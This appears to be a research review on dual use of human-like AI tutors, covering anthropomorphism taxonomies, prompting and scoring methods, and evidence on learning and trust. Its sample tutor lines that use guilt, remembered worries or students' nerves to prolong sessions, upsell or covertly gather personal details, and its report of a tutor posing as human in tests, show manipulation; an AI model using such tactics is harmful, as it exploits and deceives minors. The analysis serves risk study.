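# Dual use of human-like AI tutors: emotional manipulation and surveillance

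## Human-like tutors and the meaning of dual use

An AI tutor is software that teaches through dialogue. Most AI tutors run on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing and that developers then train further to hold a conversation. Many have human-like traits, such as a name, a voice, first-person speech, expressed emotion or a memory of earlier sessions, which invite people to treat the system as a person. Researchers study these traits hoping to build tutors that help students learn more. A company might use the same knowledge to pressure students into spending more time or money, or a school might use it to watch them more closely than they realise. "Dual use" means that something can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

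### From AutoTutor to language models

Conversational computer tutors are much older than language models. *AutoTutor and Family* (Nye, Graesser and Hu, 2014) traces them to SCHOLAR, a 1970 program that took students through Socratic questioning in typed English. AutoTutor, which a group at the University of Memphis began in 1997, shows how much such a tutor could do with scripts. Its designers studied about 100 hours of sessions with ordinary human tutors, most of whom had little training, and copied their habits. Each question had a stored set of good answers and a set of common mistakes. When a student typed something, the program measured how closely the words matched each stored item, then asked for more, gave a hint, prompted for a missing word or, if all of these failed, gave the answer.

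In one physics session, a student explained to a tutoring program, without using physics terms, why two falling objects have the same acceleration. The program asked for more, hinted at acceleration, answered the student's question about what the word meant, and then asked which direction gravity acts in. The problems came from a curriculum script, as Graesser, Lu and colleagues (2004) describe in *AutoTutor*, and an animated talking head spoke the program's lines.

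People had to write all of this, whereas a developer can now produce a fluent tutor from a single prompt, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*. They note that Khanmigo, the tutor of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, already reaches millions of students. In *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents*, Li and Zheng (2026) found 52 studies of such systems from a little over two years, on subjects from primary-school astronomy to anatomy for medical students. Tes (2026) reports in *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* that the British government plans to roll out AI tutors for disadvantaged students, although researchers say the evidence for them is lacking.

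### One turn of a tutoring session

Suppose a tutor gives a student the equation 3(x + 2) = 15, and the student answers 13/3 after multiplying only the x by 3. Five steps follow.

The student's message arrives, along with whatever else the product records, such as the time taken and the number of earlier attempts.

The software then updates the student model, its stored estimate of what the student knows, feels, prefers or is likely to do. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a long-standing method for estimating what the student knows, keeps a probability of mastery for each skill. Suppose the estimate for expanding brackets is 80%, students who have the skill still slip 10% of the time, and students who lack it guess right 20% of the time. The probability that the student has the skill and answers wrong is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that the student lacks it and answers wrong is 0.2 ×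 0.8 = 0.16. After a wrong answer, the new estimate is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16), or one third, before any allowance for what the student learns from the mistake.

The language model also receives instructions from the vendor or the school with each message, which the student ordinarily does not see. These instructions set the tutor's persona, limits and aims. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the student model selects the instruction. If the error looks like a slip, the instruction is to encourage the student and suggest a check. If mastery looks unlikely, the instruction is to ask how the student reached the answer, and the student's explanation then determines whether the tutor gives a light hint or a full worked example.

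The language model writes the reply, and the product shows it as text or speaks it aloud. Finally, the software logs the exchange and the revised estimate. Both can then be used in the next turn or a later session, shown on a teacher's dashboard, or read by the vendor's developers.

Many tutors lack part of this design. According to *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026), tutors built on generative AI typically lack the structured models of subject, student and teaching method that older systems had. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies and found an explicit student model in only 20, of which 14 used it to choose a later action. Those are research papers, so the share among commercial products could be quite different. A tutor without an explicit student model still holds plenty of information about the student in the transcript. A language model can draw conclusions from it at any time,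 and outsiders will find those conclusions harder to inspect than a table of skills.

The tutor's human-like traits come from the same components. Its name and warm tone are written into the instructions, its voice is a way of delivering the reply, and its memory comes from feeding the log back into a later turn. A tutor that pressures students can be built without any additional components.

### Human-likeness and anthropomorphism

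A tutor's human-like design can lead users to anthropomorphise it, which means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes this response as largely involuntary. A cue that sufficiently resembles a person triggers it, even in people who know they are dealing with a machine. Designers add some cues on purpose, such as a name, a voice or an icon that imitates someone typing. Other cues come from the training text. Gabriel and colleagues cite an analysis in which a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained statements that would sound human-like coming from a machine, for example about crying at a film. A tutor will therefore have some human-like traits even if its developer adds none, and making one without them takes deliberate work.

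A human-like feature may not make a chatbot seem more human to its users. England's Department for Education advises that conversational tools for learning should not call themselves "I", out of concern that children will form unhealthy relationships with them. *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) discusses an experiment in which a chatbot that used "I" seemed no more human-like or trustworthy than one that used "The system", whereas adding a voice did make the chatbot feel more human. The participants were adults, so the result is little direct evidence of how children would react, but it does show that users' reactions can't be inferred from a chatbot's features without testing.

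### Persuasion, manipulation, monitoring, surveillance

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and a tutor that never persuaded anyone would not be much use. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. Suppose a tired student wants to stop. The tutor could encourage the student by pointing out that they have solved four problems and that the fifth uses the same step. Its aim is then open, and the student can check the reason. If the tutor instead says it will be lonely when the session ends, it is using guilt, which gives the student no reason to do more algebra. If the real purpose is to raise the vendor's usage figures, the tutor is also hiding its aim.

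Published definitions of manipulation differ in ways that matter for teaching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that the line between manipulation and legitimate influence is hard to draw. Taken literally, this definition would include much good teaching. Vanacore and colleagues report that expert human tutors often use indirect cues, such as remarking "interesting choice", to get students to correct themselves, and that few students could explain what the tutor was doing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) emphasizes whether the influence circumvents a person's capacity to reason. That suits tutoring better, since a hint only works if the student thinks. The same definition requires the circumvention to be deliberate, which is hard to apply to software that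 learns part of its manner from training text. If a vendor notices that its tutor uses guilt, sees that this lengthens sessions and keeps the behavior, the influence is arguably deliberate.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong, and assesses the wrongness partly by who benefits. If a tutor used guilt to get a student through an exam, the student might be better off, but it would still be manipulation.

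Monitoring means collecting information about students' work for a teaching purpose that they and their families know about. Surveillance means collecting or inferring information covertly, or for purposes other than teaching, in a way that gives the watcher power over the people watched. A weekly progress report that lists finished exercises and weak skills, and that the student can also read, is monitoring. If the vendor or school searches the same logs for signs of anxiety or trouble at home and files the results under the student's name without telling anyone, that is covert profiling, a form of surveillance.

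Affect inference, the estimation of someone's emotional state from text, voice, face, timing or behaviour, can be used for either monitoring or surveillance. Tutoring researchers took it up long before language models. D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues (2008), in *AutoTutor detects and responds to learners affective and cognitive states*, present a version of AutoTutor that detected boredom, engagement, confusion and frustration from the conversation, posture and the face, and used them to choose its next move. This is monitoring if the students know about the sensors, but it becomes surveillance if the same readings go to a head teacher as a ranking of attitudes. The distinction depends on the purpose, the recipients and what the students know, so inspecting the technology cannot settle it.

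### Dual use and who might misuse a tutor

The idea of dual use has a long history in nuclear and life-science research. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) applies it to software that simulates human behaviour. A simulation of the crowd at a large event can help planners find blind spots in an evacuation procedure, but it can also help an attacker find where an attack would do the most damage. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance of power between the institution that uses the simulation and the people it represents. Similarly, the people who configure an AI tutor and read its logs nearly always have more power than the student.

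Three parties stand out as possible misusers. They have motive and access; that is no evidence that any of them has acted.

The vendor writes the instructions and can see the logs of every student at once. If it used this position to manipulate students, it would gain longer use, renewed contracts and sales of paid upgrades. *The Hidden Puppet Master* contrasts a system's stated intentions, such as helping or informing, with possible hidden ones, such as upselling, retaining the user or steering toward an outcome, all of which have obvious commercial counterparts in tutoring. Engagement, meaning how much a student uses a product in minutes, messages or return visits, is far easier to count than learning, so even a well-meaning team that improves what it can count may drift into pressuring students without anyone deciding to. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which deals with long-term personal assistants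 in general, warns against treating engagement as a proxy for benefit for a similar reason.

Tutor logs could show school staff which students are bored, distressed, cheating or hostile, without taking up a teacher's time. Schools will often have a respectable motive for using the logs this way, since they need to notice when a child is in trouble. That probably makes it easier for monitoring to turn into surveillance, because each extra use of the logs looks like a small extension of care.

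The remaining party is anyone else with access to the data, such as an advertiser, a data broker, a company that buys a failed vendor, a government agency or a thief. Without running a tutor, this party gains a profile of what a child finds hard, when the child gets tired and which kind of encouragement works. Such a profile would otherwise be expensive to assemble, and a marketer or scammer could use it.

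### Why a tutor is a special case

Much of this would apply to any friendly chatbot with a memory, but tutors deserve separate treatment partly because of their authority. People go to a tutor to find out what is correct, and students are used to doing what teachers ask. In *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) argue that users who apply the social habits of the classroom to an AI tutor may begin to treat it as a legitimate authority, confidant or evaluator. It is unusual for a student's confidant to also mark their work. The paper synthesizes older research and draws on YouTube comments, but it includes no direct observation of pupils, so its argument is better read as a well-grounded worry than as a finding.

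Users of AI tutors are often minors, and often someone else chose the tool for them. An adult who dislikes a shopping assistant can stop using it, but students often don't have that option. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students were randomly assigned to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their existing daily remedial mathematics sessions. The tutor was set up to coach students and withhold answers. Students have about as little choice when schools buy tools in the ordinary way. Sometimes the school hasn't chosen the tool either. In August 2026, Google made its general-purpose chatbot Gemini available to American school students of all ages, and *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes schools that were still deciding whether to permit it.

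A tutor has to know what a student misunderstands to teach well, whereas a chatbot that tracks parcels needs no picture of its user's weaknesses. Adak and colleagues describe a shift in the field from tracking answers to inferring mastery, misconceptions and even emotion from the conversation. Following the standard privacy advice to collect less data therefore makes a tutor less effective. Warmth presents the same difficulty. Vanacore and colleagues report that students with a caring and supportive human tutor show higher motivation and achievement, but they leave open whether students can or should form such a relationship with software. If some of that benefit carries over, students would lose it if every human-like trait were removed.

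### The claim at issue

The central claim about dual use in this field is that a taxonomy of human-like traits, which researchers write to improve tutoring, also makes it easier to build a tutor that manipulates or monitors its users. The claim is plausible because language models need much less scripting than earlier tutors. To make AutoTutor play on guilt, an author would have had to write the guilt-inducing lines and the conditions that triggered them. With a language model, one sentence in the instructions may be enough. The harder part is now knowing which sentence to write, and a taxonomy supplies part of that knowledge because it organises the traits and often gives their expected effects on users. Luo and colleagues report a similar argument from the wider literature on language models, that capabilities built for beneficial assistance also reduce the cost and expertise required to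 cause harm. This supports the claim only by analogy, since a list of traits is much less powerful than a working model.

The main reason for doubt is that publication may add little marginal uplift, the extent to which a release makes a harmful act easier than it already was. Language models pick up human-like cues from their training text whether or not anyone publishes a list of them. A large vendor can also try ten versions of a farewell message on its own students and keep the one that holds them longest, without reading any research. If published catalogues make a difference, it is more likely to be for a small vendor or a school with no research staff. Regulators and parents could also use the same catalogue to learn what to look for, so any help it gives attackers would have to be weighed against the help it gives defenders.

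## Lists of human-like traits and how designers use them

Several taxonomies of human-like traits have appeared in the past two years. Some classify the features of a product, some classify the sentences a chatbot produces, and one matches ways of teaching to students' personalities. Some come closer than others to instructions a designer could follow.

### What the lists contain

*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest list, which sorts human-like cues into four types. Perceptual cues include the name and the avatar. Linguistic cues are choices of wording, such as "I", "maybe" and "please". Behavioural cues are actions, such as pursuing a goal unprompted or adapting to the user. Cognitive cues suggest that there is thinking behind the words, as when the system corrects itself, admits uncertainty or shows empathy. A cartoon owl that tutors mathematics would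 combine all four if it said "I think you're nearly there", suggested a break after three mistakes and then went back to correct its own hint.

Each type of cue ranges from low to high. Perceptual cues, for example, range from two dots for eyes to a face modelled on a real person. Xiao and colleagues treat the combined strength of all the cues as a single setting, α, which "designers can dial up or down" to match what the system can do. Nobody can compute α yet because, by the paper's own account, there are no measures for behavioural and cognitive cues. The paper's advice for particular uses is more usable. It recommends conversational language for education and a friendly avatar for children's learning. It advises less conversational language in finance, and fewer signs of thinking in search engines, where they could create misplaced trust.

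Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, started from what a chatbot actually writes. They read 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection of conversations, half of them random and half containing words such as "I" and "you". They added replies to 100 prompts that they had designed to draw out human-like behaviour. From these they identified 17 behaviours, in five dimensions:

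- simulating inner experience, for example by describing a thought process;
- framing the exchange as a social relationship, for example by apologising or offering to help;
- exercising autonomy, for example by explaining a decision or refusing a request;
- showing an identity, such as a personal style;
- expressing emotion, such as enthusiasm or empathy.

The coders defined human-like traits broadly. They counted "I see" as a sign of having a body, because it refers to vision, and "As an AI language model" as self-reference. A tutor that reminded a student it was only a language model would therefore raise its own score for human-likeness. That is reasonable in a catalogue, but the raw total would be a poor way for a school to decide which tutor was less human-like.

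*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) sorts systems into four levels of deception, numbered 0 to 3, by whether they claim humanlikeness, agency (acting on their own goals) or selfhood (a lasting identity with feelings). A level 0 system claims none of these. A level 1 system has some human-like features but keeps telling people that it is a machine. A level 2 system says "I" and implies that it has intentions of its own, without correcting that impression. A level 3 system claims emotions, desires or an enduring self.

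Persuasion begins at level 2, where human-like traits are "typically leveraged for persuasive purposes", and is the explicit purpose at level 3. In one example from Babel and colleagues, a robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It had more influence when it said it would be happy if they used its guess than when it said its vision system had counted the beans. Babel and colleagues put the appeal to its happiness close to level 3, a level they would permit only in rare, life-or-death cases such as preventing a suicide. They want level 1 to be the standard for most products. But they cite doubts about whether a tutor that keeps denying its agency can be effective, and they give children's educational tools as a possible use of level 2, with the sample line "I learn so much when you read to me!"

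The line between levels 2 and 3 is hard to draw. Claiming beliefs belongs to level 3 by definition, yet the examples for level 2 include an exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" A single sentence can also change a system's level. A robot vacuum cleaner that says it loves to vacuum is at level 3, but if it adds that it can't really love things, it returns to level 1. The levels are based on what a system claims, and a child who heard both sentences might well remember only the first.

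Li and Zheng's review sorts teaching software along four design dimensions: whether an agent is reactive or proactive, specialises in one subject or covers many, plays one role or several, and stands alone or connects to other systems. These are not human-like traits, but they affect when a tutor can display such traits and what information it can use to do so. A reactive tutor can be warm only when a student writes to it, while the review describes proactive tutors as monitoring student behaviour and starting conversations themselves. One of the reviewed assistants greets people as they approach. A connected tutor can also use information from other systems in its conversations. Iris, a programming tutor that runs inside a learning platform, can read the assignment and the student's code. Li and Zheng note that such access may raise privacy concerns.

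Lists specific to young people make finer distinctions. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, lists emotional support as a feature: an encouraging tone, help in graded steps and explicit encouragement for silent children. One of the systems it covers distinguished more than 23 student states. The review also lists characters that don't look human, including emus, penguins and friendly trees, and suggests that children may anthropomorphise these if their speech and movement match well. Replacing a human face with a penguin may therefore do little to make a tutor seem less like a person.

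*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) groups human-like cues into three families: signals of personhood, conduct within the conversation, and the system's place among a teenager's relationships. The research team tried out a draft in a workshop, then revised it because some categories had proved too broad to audit reliably and because the team needed to separate a supportive tone from agreement, flattery and help with thinking. A tutor's designer needs the same separation, because a "supportive" setting could otherwise increase all four at once.

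### From a row to a prompt

To control a trait on such a list, a designer names it, writes it into the tutor's instructions, scores the tutor's replies for it, and then keeps the version with the desired score or trains one to reach it.

Naming and defining a human-like trait makes it easier to prompt for and to test. The instruction "Be nice" doesn't specify which behaviors a language model should produce or a tester should count. Karami and colleagues define empathy in a chatbot's output as "recognizing, validating, or responding to another's emotional state with care". A designer could paste that definition into a prompt almost unchanged, and a tester could check replies against it.

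Experiments on human-likeness routinely do the second step, because they need versions of a chatbot that differ in one trait. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes a decision-support chatbot with three features that could each be set in two ways, giving eight versions. Its picture was a computer or a photograph of a person, its name was "bot#156" or "David", and its manner was machine-like or human-like, down to the dots that signal thinking. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied its chatbot through text alone. It sorted traits from earlier studies into two sets, one for matters such as response speed, message length and emojis, and the other for warmth and emotional language. It added traits that users had identified in the first part of the research, including typing errors, and then used system prompts to turn each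 set on or off. Neither chatbot was a tutor, but the method does not depend on the subject of the conversation.

The most direct use of a trait list in a tutor is PATS (personality-aware teaching strategies), which Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built as both a taxonomy and working software. The taxonomy links 17 teaching strategies to high and low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits commonly used in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety). For a highly extraverted student, it recommends a friendly tone and playful role-play. For an anxious one, it recommends encouragement, clear direct instruction and reassurance that mistakes are normal. Some strategies call for less warmth, such as keeping small talk to a minimum with disagreeable students.

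Two language-model components turn these rows into replies. The Strategizer chooses which of the student's personality traits to act on, given the task and the conversation so far. It then picks one or more strategies from the list for that trait and writes a short plan for using them. The Responder receives the plan, the student's personality, the last four utterances and a summary of earlier ones, and writes the reply. Suppose an anxious child who is describing a picture says, "I'll only get it wrong." The Strategizer might select the anxiety trait and the strategy of normalising errors, and plan to reassure the child and ask something smaller. The Responder might then write, "It's fine to get it wrong. What colour is the dragon?" Before later replies, the Strategizer checks whether the strategy is complete.

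Rooein and colleagues had reason to think that tutors don't adapt to a student's personality by themselves. They examined 281 chat logs from a high school in Verona, where 110 students aged 16 to 21 had also taken a personality test. The tutor, which ran on GPT-4o, mostly just answered questions, whatever the student's personality. The researchers then tested PATS on simulated primary-school pupils, using another language model to play 32 personality profiles. Four expert teachers compared samples of these dialogues with samples from two simpler tutors, and preferred PATS for motivation, empathy and every other quality they rated.

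The test shows that a list can steer a tutor's manner in ways that teachers recognise and like. No real child took part, so it can't show that anyone learned more. The test also supplied each pupil's personality to the software, whereas a product would have to infer it from past conversations, as the paper envisages, or give children a questionnaire. The list also controlled the tutor less tightly than the table suggests. PATS used only 12 of the 17 strategies, and encouragement made up 38% of its choices and step-by-step help another 21%.

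The planning method isn't specific to teaching. The Strategizer selects from whatever list it receives for whatever task the prompt describes, so the list could instead contain sales techniques sorted by personality.

### Scoring a trait up or down

Designers state the traits they want in a prompt and use a score to check whether the tutor shows them. In an early, well-documented case, developers tested for a trait they wanted to remove. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes LearnLM-Tutor, which Google made by further training its Gemini 1.0 model on examples of good tutoring. The first version often pretended to be human in these tests, possibly because Google had trained it on transcripts of human tutors, some of whom mentioned their own experiences.

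For each unwanted behaviour, the team assembled questions or conversations likely to provoke it, collected the tutor's replies, and had a second language model, the "critic", rate them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Behaviour | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses as a person | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Shares sensitive personal details about itself | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
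| Pretends to have created the lesson | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Pretends to see | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pretends to control the screen | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Jurenka and colleagues credit the improvement to safety fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on difficult questions paired with the answers they wanted. The test questions were meant to provoke these behaviors, so the scores don't measure how often they occur in ordinary lessons. At version 1, the tutor had almost stopped pretending to be human, but its score for pretending to have created the lesson hadn't changed. Its score for pretending to see got worse for two versions before it improved. These human-like traits evidently changed separately, so a developer who tracked only whether the tutor pretended to be human would have missed the other two.

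The second row matters most for manipulation and surveillance. The team measured it because a tutor that appears to confide in students could create inappropriate closeness or encourage them to share sensitive information in return. A company that wanted that information could run the same test and keep the version that scored highest.

Google's team also searched for the highest-scoring replies as part of its safety testing. To find failures, it sampled several replies at each stage of a conversation and kept those that most violated a given policy, according to another language model. It then rephrased these as the student's next question and repeated the process. The team did this to find bad behaviour and train it away, but whether the procedure makes a tutor safer depends on what the developer does with the conversations it finds.

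These tests were for one company's tutor. Three of the LearnLM researchers then worked on AnthroBench, a more general, public tool presented in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025). It covers 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building. One language model plays a user and talks to the model under test for five turns, starting from each of 960 opening messages. Three judge models check every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counts as present if two of the three find it. AnthroBench measures the remaining behaviour, the use of words like "I", by counting those words.

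For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test that asked only one question would often have missed them. Human-like behaviour in one reply also made more of it likely in the next. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four models, all from 2024, and found that relationship-building was the most frequent category in each. Those profiles are now out of date, but the method works on any chatbot that produces text. The scenarios covered friendship, life coaching, careers and general planning, but not lessons, and rates were highest in friendship and life coaching. A tutor that moves from discussing algebra to discussing a student's worries may therefore become more human-like just as the student becomes more vulnerable.

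To check that AnthroBench scores reflected what people perceive, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote two prompts for the same Gemini model, one asking for many of the listed behaviours and the other for few. The two versions' scores differed in every category. The researchers then had 1,101 adults talk to one version or the other for 10 to 20 minutes. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version averaged 4 and the second 3.25. The experiment went most of the way from listing human-like traits to controlling them in a model, but it did not test how such traits affect students' learning or trust.

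The last step is to use the score to select replies or train the model. Suppose that 30% of a tutor's replies express empathy. The vendor has the model write four replies to every message, and a judge model picks the one the student sees. If the judge is set to pick empathetic replies, the student gets one unless all four lack empathy, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the judge is set to avoid them, the student gets one only when all four express empathy, which happens 0.3⁴ of the time, or less than 1%. This assumes that the replies are independent and that the judge is never wrong, so real figures would be less extreme. Training the model on the chosen replies would make the change lasting, and the vendor would no longer need to generate four replies each time.

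These methods still have gaps. AnthroBench evaluates only text, so it can't measure the warmth of a voice. Automated judges make mistakes, though for most behaviours human raters also recognised more than 85% of the instances the judges flagged. A vendor can also score minutes of use instead of a trait, and the selection will then favour whichever traits keep students talking.

### One trait, three settings

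Memory of past conversations is an example of a control that a small change can turn from helpful to harmful. It appears in several of the lists under different names. Babel and colleagues treat an identity that endures across interactions as part of selfhood. Xiao and colleagues list adaptation to the user as a behavioural cue, and recommend systems that keep adjusting their human-likeness to each user's preferences. Rooein and colleagues introduce the student's personality in one of their comparison prompts with the words "From your previous interactions with the student".

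Suppose a 13-year-old uses a tutor on Tuesday, and the software saves three notes: she gets stuck on common denominators, she is nervous before tests, and she has fallen out with a friend. When she returns on Thursday, the software adds the notes to the language model's instructions. The notes, the software that retrieves them, the language model and the friendly persona are the same in all three columns below. The vendor or school changes only the goal and who receives the data, and the goal determines the tutor's words and the measure of success.

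| | Teaching | Selling | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the instructions | Help her add fractions unaided | Get her family to buy the premium plan | Find out about problems in her personal life |
| What the tutor says | "I remember common denominators were tricky. Shall we start there?" | "I remember how nervous you get before tests. On the premium plan I could help you the night before." | "I remember you'd fallen out with your friend. How are things now?" |
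| Measure of success | Later problems solved without hints | Upgrades sold | Personal details obtained |
| Who receives the data | The student and her teacher, with her knowledge | The vendor's sales team | School staff, without her knowledge |

All three sentences are friendly, and a kind teacher might well say the third. A parent who read only that line could not tell whether the tutor was being considerate or collecting information. To find out, the parent would need to see the tutor's instructions, its measure of success and who can read the notes.

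The sales line is the easiest to recognise only because it mentions the product. A more careful designer could have the tutor bring up the student's nerves on Thursday and put the offer in an email to her parents on Friday, so neither message would look suspicious by itself.

A designer can also separate the use of memory from the human-like way of expressing it. "Your last session ended at question 4" doesn't present the tutor as a person. "I remember where we stopped" implies a continuing companion, which puts it around level 2 of the deception framework, and "I've been thinking about you since Tuesday" is clearly level 3. The tutor can generate any of these sentences from the same note, and the first is enough to resume the lesson in the right place. A designer who chooses one of the others therefore needs another reason, such as motivating the student or keeping her as a customer.

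### What the authors say about use and misuse

Most of these researchers say they wrote for people who build products. Xiao and colleagues offer "actionable levers for practitioners". Karami and colleagues expect their list to help with prompt engineering, "enabling fine-tuned control over anthropomorphic expression". *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* focuses on young people's wellbeing, but it also relates its categories to levers that product teams already recognise, including persona, tone and engagement patterns.

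Xiao and colleagues address misuse most directly. They acknowledge that their taxonomy could inform "more persuasive or emotionally manipulative systems" in commercial, surveillance and political settings. To reduce this risk, they suggest indicators that help people interpret the system, limits on how human-like it may be, and gated release, which gives access only to approved users or under enforced conditions. They leave developing all three to future work. Ibrahim and colleagues also accept that others may use their findings to amplify human-like behaviour to manipulate people, but believe that "a greater risk lies in lacking systematic measurement". They published their code and test questions.

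Other warnings concern human-like products in general. Jurenka and colleagues studied several risks of their tutor, including persuasion, emotional dependency and the monitoring of students' emotions. Karami and colleagues warn that human-like systems can manipulate emotions for commercial purposes, but don't discuss whether their own list could help someone do it. Babel and colleagues assume in their framework that designers mean well. They concede that "not every revenue-oriented organization necessarily shares" this value, and call for legislation to deal with those that don't.

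A table that matches ways of influencing children to their personalities is an obvious candidate for misuse, but Rooein and colleagues don't mention this. Their ethics section covers review-board approval, the limits of simulated students and the danger of trusting language models too much. They do treat personality tests as sensitive data, and give this as one reason for using simulations. They also ask that their data be used only for academic research, but the annotated dialogues are under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

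## Effects of human-like traits on learning, trust and attachment

Experiments, mostly on adults, have tested some of the effects that taxonomies predict for human-like traits. Many measured what people thought of a chatbot rather than what they learned from it.

### Learning

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on teaching illustrations with human features, such as blood platelets with arms and legs. In one series, primary and secondary school students remembered more, and applied it better to new problems, when the drawings had some human detail. But students who saw the most human detail did no better than those who saw the least, possibly because the extra detail took up attention. The paper also cites a meta-analysis which found that faces and pleasant colours in teaching materials tend to improve comprehension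 and retention, particularly for younger students. This is weak evidence about AI tutors, because the meta-analysis's average covers colour as well as faces, and a drawing can't hold a conversation.

Animated teaching characters, which researchers call pedagogical agents, have a more mixed record. Sonlu, Bendiksen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Effects of Embodiment and Personality Expression on Learning* that in earlier studies they made lessons more enjoyable and motivating but did not reliably increase students' knowledge, because a moving figure also distracts. Two-dimensional characters sometimes did better than three-dimensional ones.

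Sonlu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with GPT-3.5. Some participants had a friendly, outgoing teacher and others a reserved, unfriendly one. Each teacher appeared either as voice and text alone or as an animated person. Participants rated all the versions positively and found the friendly ones more engaging. However, participants rated their own learning. The instructions for the unfriendly teacher also asked for "short and unfriendly answers", so people may have disliked the shortness as much as the manner.

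*Enhancing online learning outcomes through virtual companion AI* tests one human-like trait more directly. Seventy participants did online learning tasks with an AI companion that had a human-like identity, with one that had none, or with a human companion. The researchers used questionnaires, eye tracking and recordings of brain activity. Participants learned more with the AI that had an identity than with the one without, and about as much as with the human. The identity drew some attention away from the task, but the researchers conclude that its emotional benefits made up for this. In their analysis, a sense of company helped only when it also produced positive emotions. Humanities and social science students responded to it more than science and engineering students did.

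The comparison with human company is the least certain part of this result. If the researchers divided the 70 people evenly into three groups, each group had about 23. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be very large in education. A human companion could therefore be considerably better than the AI without the difference showing up in the experiment.

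Getting students to do more doesn't guarantee that they learn more. A trial with 1,059 participants compared three AI tutors over six weeks of ordinary work in an introductory programming course, with students switching between tutors. One tutor was a baseline with some teaching constraints, another took students through planning, monitoring and reflection, and the third encouraged progressively deeper kinds of engagement. The tutors showed no statistically significant difference on any of the four preregistered main measures. Yet students using the two more elaborate tutors spent more time on their tasks, wrote longer messages and made more constructive contributions.

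The trial did not vary human-like traits. Because every student had an AI tutor, it also can't show whether such tutors are better than no tutor. It does show how a vendor could be misled by its own figures, because the two elaborate tutors would have looked like clear improvements on minutes and message length.

Students' opinions can mislead in the same way. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compared a programming tutor that asked Socratic questions with one that suggested better prompts for students to use with a language model. Students learned more with the Socratic tutor. The researchers suspect that ratings of the prompt-suggesting tutor mainly reflected how easy it was to use, since students could copy and paste its suggestions. Adak and colleagues conclude from their synthesis that AI tutors can improve learning under some conditions, but they found little evidence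 on whether the gains last or carry over to new problems. Evidence that a trait makes a tutor more pleasant is therefore only weak evidence that it helps students learn.

### Believing that a tutor is human

A tutor's behaviour and a student's beliefs about the tutor usually change together. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, separated them by having one researcher play both a "human" tutor and an "AI" tutor. The 27 participants, introductory computer science students aged 18 and 19, chatted by text with each tutor for about half an hour, practising how to explain Python code in plain English. The researchers told students that the supposed AI's replies were slow because they had been delayed to allow time for reflection. From the eleventh participant on, the person playing the tutor did not know which label the student had seen.

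After each session, students rated how much the tutor supported their autonomy, how competent they felt, how connected they felt to the tutor ("relatedness") and how much they enjoyed the session.

| Median rating | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p-value | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support (out of 36) | 29 | 27 | 0.079 | 0.34 |
| Competence (out of 12) | 10 | 10 | 0.805 | 0.05 |
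| Relatedness (out of 24) | 19 | 16 | 0.038 | 0.40 |
| Enjoyment (out of 12) | 11 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.38 |

Because they made four comparisons, Vu and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the differences met that threshold. The ratings alone don't establish that the label matters. The interviews provide some evidence that it matters for relatedness, since eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. One objected to the AI's "haha" because it wasn't really laughing. Others found encouragement from the AI motivating, and one took it well "regardless of the tutor".

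Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the tutor labelled as human, and one said that an AI wouldn't judge their mistakes. Some found the pressure useful because it made them try harder. A shy student might ask an AI more questions, and perhaps also tell it more about other things.

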